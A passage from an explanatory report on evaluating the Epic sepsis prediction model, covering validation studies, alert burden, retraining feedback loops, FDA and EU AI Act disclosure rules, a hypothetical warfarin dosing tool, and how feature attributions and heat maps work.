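In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says "they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". If doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis, it might not count as a case.

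A related problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors have ordered antibiotics for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950, a model that simply flags every patient with an antibiotic order has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. Doctors learn nothing from its alerts, however, because they placed the orders themselves.

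A later study measured this effect in about 77,000 adults at the same Michigan hospital system. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports these results for the Epic model:

| Scores included | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

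An order for a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, suggests that a doctor already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an even lower figure from the same research, an AUROC of 0.47 before treatment began.

The 2021 test differed from Epic's in its definition of sepsis, its timing and its hospital, so we can't tell from it how much each difference contributed to the gap in results. The later study kept the hospital the same and changed only which scores counted. Performance dropped from 87 to 62 per cent, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and those of Singh's team. Timing alone could explain that gap, although the other differences probably contributed.

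Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that very ill patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis. But the model also did badly in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent and a median warning time of zero minutes there.

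Many medical models are never tested on outside data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, reviewed 26 studies and found only one that had tested a finished model on an independent group of people. That model's AUROC was 0.746 in the developers' own data, but 0.590 and 0.523 in two outside groups.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and pointed to the 183 patients, whom the model would probably have identified in time and doctors might otherwise have missed.

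The point about the 183 patients is fair, because the alert is meant to find patients whom doctors overlook. Whether those patients would have benefited depends on how staff respond when seven out of eight alerts are false. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33 per cent. It would not have changed the AUROC.

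If every hospital has to tune the model, a hospital can't use the developer's published accuracy to predict how the model will perform there. It needs to run its own test, but many hospitals introduce such tools without one.

### A version trained on each hospital's patients

Epic released a second version in 2022, an ensemble of decision trees that a hospital can have trained on its own records. Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected if a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

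Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study. Each system had adapted the model to its own patients, and the researchers excluded all scores from after the onset of sepsis. To compare the systems, they set each threshold so that the model detected 60 per cent of cases:

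| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the first version at every site. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were correct. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

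The exclusion in the last row of the table has a large effect on the sensitivity. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score during a patient's first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients still need a diagnosis, as do the patients whose eye photographs were rejected. If the excluded sepsis cases count as missed, the sensitivity falls from 60 to 42 per cent in Michigan and from 60 to 54 per cent at Emory.

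A hospital can't copy another's threshold either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Because each organisation can train its own copy, dozens of different models may be in use under one name. A good result in Ohio is evidence that Epic's method can produce a good model, but a hospital in Texas still has to test the copy it receives.

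### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested its copy before deciding whether to use it. It trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, then ran it in silent mode in 2024. In silent mode, the software calculates and stores its scores but doesn't show them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis:

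| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alerts | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The highest AUROC does not coincide with the highest share of correct alerts. Fewer than half as many patients have sepsis under SEP-1 as under Sepsis-3, so even a model that ranks patients more accurately under SEP-1 raises more false alerts for each true one.

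The overall AUROC of 0.89 also includes many easy cases. In 68 per cent of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3 per cent of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Doctors are more likely to need help with these patients, because many are clearly ill but don't have sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results support this for scores from before a culture or antibiotic order, but with only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which reflects the share of alerts that are correct across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so the two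 results are hard to interpret together.

The calibration was relatively poor. A score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. When the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 5 percentage points, which is more than the average risk of 2.9 per cent. A nurse should therefore treat the score as a ranking of patients by risk.

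The Sepsis-3 definition leaves one of the original problems unsolved, because a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor eventually orders a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspect an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and any alert is treated as false. Studies that use this definition can show that the model warns earlier than doctors do, but not that it finds patients doctors would never have noticed. To measure that, physicians would have to review a sample of records by hand, including those of patients never treated for sepsis.

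### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most evaluations give each patient one result, based on the highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested whether this makes a model look better than it is. They ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without training it on local patients, and analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways:

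| | One result per patient | Repeated results during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Correct alerts | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the second analysis, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and repeated this every hour.

Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday, but develops sepsis only on Friday, shortly after a third alert. The first analysis counts this patient as one success, because it considers only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis. It leaves out the two earlier false alerts that the nurses received. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alert, because they typically stayed about five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

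The second analysis is closer to what nurses experience, but its results depend on its eight-hour limit. An alert ten hours before onset counts as false, although it could have been useful. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour limit, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues found 0.62. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the methods also differed.

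Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts suppress later correct ones, as when a false alert at 8 a.m. mutes a correct one at 2 p.m. A hospital should therefore test the model together with its muting rule.

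### What to measure before alerts go live

A silent test lets a hospital measure the model without exposing patients to its mistakes. Goh and colleagues advise users to build a test set in which the condition is as common as it is in practice, and a silent test on consecutive patients does this automatically. The evaluations of the Epic model suggest what the hospital should report:

1. The definition of sepsis and the time of onset, with a manual review of some records.
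2. Sensitivity and correct alerts at the planned threshold, separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76 respectively.
3. The same figures using only scores from before a clinician first suspected sepsis.
4. The number of alerts per day under the planned muting rule.
5. The median warning time, and how many patients receive too little warning to matter.
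6. The share of patients with sepsis for whom the model had no usable score.
7. Calibration, if staff will see a number as well as an alert.
8. Results by age, sex and ethnic group.

A hospital can use the number of alerts per day to judge whether it has enough staff to respond. Mass General Brigham had about 1,180 encounters a day during its test. At a threshold of 9, the model would have detected 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21.2 per cent of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. About 29 of those 250 patients would have had sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes, the false alerts alone would have required about 37 hours of work a day.

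A silent test can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. Dutta and colleagues mention one study of the first version in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after alerts began. But that study compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with sepsis would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. A hospital could get better evidence by introducing the alerts on randomly chosen wards first.

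Once the alerts are live, a nurse can check whether the patient arrived less than an hour ago and has no blood count yet, and she can examine the patient for signs of infection. If the display lists the reasons for a high score and the main one is an antibiotic order, she knows the alert adds little to what the doctor already suspects. The absence of an alert should give her little reassurance, since the model misses many cases.

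### When alerts change the next training data

Patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, so a model that nobody updates can become less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used across US veterans' hospitals whose false alarms increased over time. It also cites a kidney injury study in which updating the model could improve its performance. But once staff act on a model's alerts, the records used to retrain it include the effects of those alerts.

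A simple simulation shows what can happen. A hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have a particular combination of fast pulse and low blood pressure. Without an alert, 30 per cent of this group develop sepsis, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. The model gives an alert if it predicts a risk of at least 10 per cent. Staff act on 90 per cent of alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 80 per cent of the patients who would otherwise have developed it. (These effects are deliberately large.) Each year, the developer retrains the model on the previous year's records:

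| Year | Predicted risk for the group | Alerts | Sepsis cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 84 |
| 2 | 8.4% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 84 |

In the first year, the alerts prevent 216 of the 300 expected cases. After retraining on that year's records, the model predicts a sepsis risk of only 8.4 per cent for these patients and stops giving alerts for them, so the cases that the alerts had prevented occur again. An ordinary calibration test on the first year's records would not have caught the problem, because the predicted risk and the observed frequency are both 8.4 per cent. The prediction is correct for patients who receive an alert, but the hospital needs to know the risk without one.

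Keeping the older records in the training data delays the problem. If the developer gives the year before the alerts began the same weight as each later year, the predicted risk doesn't fall below 10 per cent until the alerts have run for 13 years.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a patient has a virus and failing kidneys. An alert leads the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and the record now meets the Sepsis-3 definition. If 130 out of 1,000 alerts are correct and 5 per cent of the other 870 are recorded as sepsis in this way, the share of correct alerts appears to rise from 13 to about 17 per cent. A model retrained on those records will learn to give more alerts of the same kind.

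Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the frequency of sepsis after the new version began giving alerts, which is somewhat reassuring. But alerts can lower the recorded frequency by preventing cases and raise it by prompting precautionary orders, so the two effects could partly cancel out. The four health systems had also used the first version, so their earlier records already included responses to its alerts.

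Developers can reduce the problem by recording every alert and the treatment that followed, and analysing those patients separately. A comparison group without alerts would give the clearest answer. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but considered this impossible because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

### When a more accurate update makes care worse

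Clinicians learn where a model tends to fail and pay more attention to those patients. Retraining can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 80 are on medical wards and 20 are recovering from surgery. The nurses know that the old model is poor at detecting sepsis after surgery, so they check surgical patients closely and find three-quarters of the cases it misses. On the medical wards, they rely on the model:

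| Patients with sepsis found | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| By the model, on medical wards | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| By the model, after surgery | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| By the model in total | 76 | 80 |
| By nurses, among the surgical patients it missed | 12 | 3 |
| By the model and nurses together | 88 | 83 |

The update raises the model's sensitivity from 76 to 80 per cent, but the hospital finds five fewer patients with sepsis because the nurses are still looking for the old model's mistakes, while the new model's mistakes are on the medical wards. If someone told the nurses about the change, they could adjust, though they might need months of experience to learn the new pattern as well as they knew the old one.

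Developers can find such changes by running both versions on the same patients and counting those the old version detected but the new one missed. In this example, there are at least eight. This kind of comparison was possible in Wong and colleagues' study because the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. The new version did better on average, but it may still miss some patients the old one would have found.

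The hospital also has to reset the threshold after retraining. The four health systems in that study needed thresholds between 14 and 37 for the same sensitivity, so a score of 20 may mean something different after retraining than it did before. As with the helicopter estimator's replaceable data file, every result needs checking again even if the software around the model stays the same.

### Approving changes in advance

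A developer normally needs new FDA authorisation before significantly changing a medical device. A model that needs regular retraining could therefore require repeated applications for similar changes. To avoid this, the FDA allows developers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes described in it without a new application, as long as the developer follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

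A plan has three parts. For a hypothetical sepsis alert, they might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the developer intends to make | Retrain the model once a year on each hospital's adult patients, with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results it must achieve | Test on three months of later patients, and release the update only if it meets fixed limits for sensitivity, false alerts and newly missed cases |
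| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Earlier alerts may have prevented sepsis in some patients, so analyse patients with and without alerts separately |

The developer would have to apply for a new authorisation to extend the alert to children, because the plan's description covers only adults. If an update failed one of the tests, the developer could not release it under the plan.

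The value of a plan depends on its tests. A protocol that checked only calibration on recent records would approve the first harmful update above, since the retrained model matched the previous year's records perfectly. To stop that update, the developer would need to estimate what each patient's risk would have been without an alert, which can't be done from recent records alone. The second update would pass a protocol that required only higher overall sensitivity, but the limit on newly missed cases would stop it if the developer set that limit below eight in 100.

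The developer's tests also can't cover everything that varies between hospitals, such as staffing and the muting rule. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals recheck a model's local performance after any change to the model, its data or its version, and that they be ready to return to the previous version. They say these safeguards still need testing, because there is little evidence yet that such governance reduces harm to patients. For a sepsis alert, the hospital could run the update silently beside the current version for a few weeks. Before switching over, it could tell the nurses which kinds of patient the new version is more likely to miss.

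## What American and European law requires developers to disclose

A hospital could interpret Epic's accuracy figures only if it knew how Epic had defined sepsis and which scores it had counted. American and European law both call for developers of medical software to disclose this kind of information. In the United States, a developer whose software lets doctors review the basis of its recommendations may not need FDA authorisation. In the European Union, disclosure is one of several duties and does not exempt a developer from regulation.

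### Four conditions for exemption in the United States

American law generally treats software as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software, which helps health professionals decide on a patient's care. Exempt software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
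2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it last revised on 29 January 2026. Under this interpretation, LumineticsCore is a device no matter how much its developer discloses, because it analyses photographs. The FDA also gives a sepsis alert as an example of a device, because it provides a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

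The developer of exempt software doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence of accuracy before selling it. The professional's review therefore replaces the regulator's, and how well it works depends heavily on what the professional can see.

### What a professional must be able to review

To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
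- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have
- the general approach, such as a statistical model or a panel of experts
- the data behind it, in enough detail for doctors to judge whether those patients resemble their own
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

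The purpose, inputs and data help the user do the range check. The general approach and the patient's own facts help with the explanation check, and the validation results help the user judge whether to believe the prediction.

One FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, shows how much detail the agency expects. The developer states the program's purpose and intended patients, summarizes its performance, and tells doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers the program a device because doctors can't see which facts it takes from the medical record, how the training cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

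These expectations apply however complex the software is and even if its workings are a trade secret. A developer could therefore use a neural network and list the variables that influenced each output. But the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that such a list reflects what the network computed. It says only that some developers may need usability tests.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The agency sets no time limit, so developers have to work from its examples. It considers predicting whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours too urgent, but not suggesting several options for intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests.

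### What changed from the 2022 guidance

FDA staff presented the earlier rules in Fulmer and Paulsen (2022), *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, and the current ones in Faruq and Deoras (2026), *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The main differences are:

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list of options | The software is a device | The software is still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
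| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation condition and the independent-review condition | Fail only the independent-review condition |
| How the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |
| Presentation | No advice on the amount of information | The most relevant information first, with further detail available, to avoid overload |

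The change for urgent decisions makes little practical difference, since software must meet every condition to be exempt. The change for single recommendations matters more. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now reach doctors without FDA authorisation, although it is still legally a device.

Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 version despite its title, includes a warning that people may be more likely to accept a single answer than to choose uncritically from a list. The FDA omitted this warning in 2026, when it relaxed its policy on single answers. If the warning was right, the new policy covers software whose users are less likely to carry out the review that justifies the exemption.

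Developers had complained about the 2022 version. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), mentions critics who thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", because it was unclear how developers could explain a recommendation without revealing trade secrets. They find the new version clearer, although the list of recommended disclosures is largely the same. They also consider it unusual that the FDA made revisions of this size without asking for public comment.

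### Five articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses a system the "deployer". When a doctor uses a system at work, the hospital is the deployer, so it has to pass the developer's information on to the doctor.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

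| Article | Who must act | Main duty | User's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Supply instructions that cover the purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits | Range, explanation and prediction |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can monitor, interpret and override it | Explanation and prediction |
| 15 | Developer | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Prediction |
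| 26 | Organisation using the system | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it | Range and prediction |
| 86 | Organisation using the system | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Explanation |

Article 13 is the closest European equivalent of the FDA's list. Developers must always state the intended purpose, the accuracy that users can expect, and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must give results for particular groups and describe suitable input data only "when appropriate", and provide information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". The article therefore requires more about the range and the prediction than about the explanation. Developers must also disclose any changes they planned before the initial assessment, much as they would in an FDA change control plan.

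Under Article 14, the developer must either build in measures for human oversight or tell the hospital which ones to set up. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard its output. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a doctor who knows about the bias can still miss a wrong dose.

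Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The appropriate level could be quite different for a dose tool and a triage system, and the developer has to justify its choice. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs, a problem similar to the one in the sepsis retraining simulation.

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions and, if it controls the input data, to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. The people it appoints to oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

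Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient might be able to use it after emergency triage but not after a doctor followed a dosing tool's recommendation. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it can help someone challenge a mistake but can't help the doctor avoid it.

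### The new application dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Articles | Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 15 and 26 | Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| 13, 14, 15 and 26 | AI in medical devices and other products under Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
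| 86 | Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The new dates in the first two rows come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that they apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general application date hasn't changed for provisions without a date of their own, so the right formally applies already. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is one of the postponed provisions, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

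A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to its type generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A dose tool that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. European medical-device law, which already requires instructions for use, would still apply to it.

Even the 2028 duties could become narrower for medical devices, because the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product-safety law already protects people equally well.

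### A tool that recommends a warfarin dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose with the help of the INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots. The usual target is between 2 and 3. Suppose a company sells a tool that takes a patient's recent INR results, current dose, age, liver tests and other medicines, and predicts next week's INR for several possible doses. (The tool and its figures are invented.)

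In the United States, the tool could qualify for the exemption. Test results in a medical record count as medical information, and a few INR tests over several weeks would probably not count as a pattern, though the FDA treats repeated readings of a heart-damage marker over 24 hours as one. Two neighbouring doses are often both reasonable, and in that case the policy on single recommendations would not apply, so the developer should show a list of doses. A version for patients would be a device, like the insulin calculator among the FDA's examples. A version for treating a patient who is already bleeding would also be a device, because that decision is urgent.

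In the European Union, the tool would be a medical device. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs an outside assessment there, so the tool would also be high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer would have to tell users roughly the same things in both places:

| Check | What the developer tells the user | FDA guidance | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | For adults who have taken warfarin for at least a month, except pregnant women and people with mechanical heart valves | Intended patients | Article 13 |
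| Range | Needs an INR from the past three days and a complete list of medicines | Inputs and their quality | Article 13, when appropriate |
| Range | Trained on 40,000 patients at six hospitals, of whom 300 had severe liver disease | Data | Article 13, when appropriate |
| Explanation | The main reason for suggesting a lower dose is an INR of 3.4 | Facts about the patient | Article 13, where applicable, and Article 14 |
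| Explanation | The list of medicines is four months old | Missing or unexpected inputs | Not named, but Article 14 covers noticing anomalies |
| Prediction | At two other hospitals, the prediction was wrong by more than 1.0 for 5% of all patients and 10% of those with severe liver disease | Validation results | Articles 13 and 15 |
| Prediction | At 35 milligrams a week, the predicted INR is 2.5, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.3 | Interval not specifically requested | Interval not specifically requested |

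A developer could leave out the interval in the last row and still provide everything either text specifically lists. The nurse would see a prediction of 2.5, in the middle of the target range, without learning that the INR could easily end up outside it.

The age of the medicines list could matter even more. Suppose a 74-year-old woman has an INR of 2.4, and the tool suggests that she stay on 35 milligrams a week. Two days earlier, another clinic prescribed co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, but her record doesn't include it. An explanation such as "INR stable and within target" would accurately describe the tool's reasoning but give the nurse no cause for concern. If the nurse sees that the list is four months old, she has a reason to ask about new medicines.

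### Whether users can carry the responsibility

The main criticism of both laws is that disclosure moves responsibility to users who may lack the time or data to check the model's recommendations. A nurse who advises 40 warfarin patients a day and reviews each recommendation for four minutes spends two hours and 40 minutes on reviews. If the clinic bought the tool to save time, she will probably skip many of them. When a dose turns out to be wrong, the developer can point to a limitation it disclosed.

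Lack of data is harder to solve. Suppose the clinic has 20 patients with severe liver disease, and the tool makes large errors for 20 per cent of such patients rather than the published 10 per cent. If the clinic checks one prediction for each patient, it would expect four large errors, but 41 per cent of the time it would find three or fewer. Finding four wouldn't prove the published rate wrong, because even if that rate were correct, the clinic would find at least four about 13 per cent of the time.

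The FDA accounts for users' limited time by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption. In its examples of exempt software, it expects the intended professionals to have enough time and training to assess the evidence. It also wants developers to put the most important information first. But these expectations concern the developer's intended user, and the FDA doesn't check whether a particular clinic has enough nurses.

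Under the AI Act, several parties remain responsible. The developer must meet the accuracy and design requirements whatever it discloses, and the hospital must support the people who oversee the system. This is a better approach, though the Act doesn't specify how much time that support must include. The Omnibus also weakened organisations' related duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Instead, they must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

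The criticism therefore applies most strongly to exempt American software, since no regulator examines it before sale and it goes unchecked if the user skips the review. Because data are lacking, someone also needs to combine results from many clinics. If 50 clinics each reported on 20 patients with severe liver disease, the developer would see about 200 large errors instead of the expected 100, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect such data after release, though according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission still has to issue guidance on this monitoring. The FDA's device rules do not require developers of exempt tools to collect these data.

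## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

The American exemption for decision-support software assumes that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a model's advice, with or without explanations, and counting how many of the model's mistakes they accept. In most of these experiments, explanations made no difference or led people to accept more mistakes.

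*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes as a reason that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that verifying must be easier than solving the problem without help.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model predicts that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A user who sees only this prediction has to solve the maze or trust the model. If the model also draws the path, the user can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. This can be faster than solving the maze, which may require trying every branch.

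Suppose solving the maze takes time s, checking a path takes time c, and the model is right with probability a. A user who checks first, and solves the maze only if the path fails, spends on average

c + (1 − a)s

This is less than s if c < a × s. With a maze that takes five minutes to solve and a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, a 20-second check reduces the average time to 80 seconds. If the check took four minutes, the user would save no time.

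A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can reliably tell when it is right. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a model sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right for only 10 per cent of them, but its explanations let users recognise every right answer. A person who is 80 per cent accurate alone accepts those answers and classifies the other images unaided, so together the person and the model classify 82 per cent of images correctly (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82).

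A small change to the question can remove the advantage. If the maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest, a valid path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that showing one path would not help, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Even in the original maze, a path that crosses a wall rules out only that path, since a valid one may still exist.

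When a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis in the next eight hours, users have no series of steps they can follow to check the prediction. The usual explanation shows which inputs influenced the model.

### How feature attributions and heat maps work

A feature attribution scores each input by its influence on a prediction. One simple method replaces an input with a typical value and measures how much the prediction changes. LIME, a common method for text, makes many copies of a document with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each word's weight is its score, and the software highlights the words with the highest scores.

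These methods approximate the model, and the approximation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 90 per cent risk if a patient has a fast pulse, low blood pressure or both, and a 10 per cent risk otherwise. If a patient has both, replacing either reading alone with a normal value leaves the predicted risk at 90 per cent. The simple method therefore gives both readings a score of zero, although together they raised the risk by 80 percentage points.

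Shapley values, another common method, avoid this result by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging their effects. Whichever reading comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 40. A doctor could receive either pair of scores for the same patient and the same model. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023) describes research in which common methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most and even about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most developers in that research settled these conflicts with arbitrary rules, such as choosing their favourite method.

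For images, the explanation is usually a heat map. A widely used method called Grad-CAM takes one of the network's last layers, which consists of a stack of coarse grids. Each grid has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. The method then works as follows:

1. For each grid A_k, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average over the grid is its weight, w_k.
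2. Combine the grids into a heat map, H = ReLU(Σ w_k A_k).
3. Stretch H to the size of the image and colour the high values red.

If the grids have 7 × 7 cells and an X-ray is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A red patch may contain a rib, some fluid and the edge of the heart, and the doctor can't tell which of them the network used. The ReLU also removes every negative value, so areas that counted against the diagnosis don't appear.

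### A faithful explanation of a wrong answer

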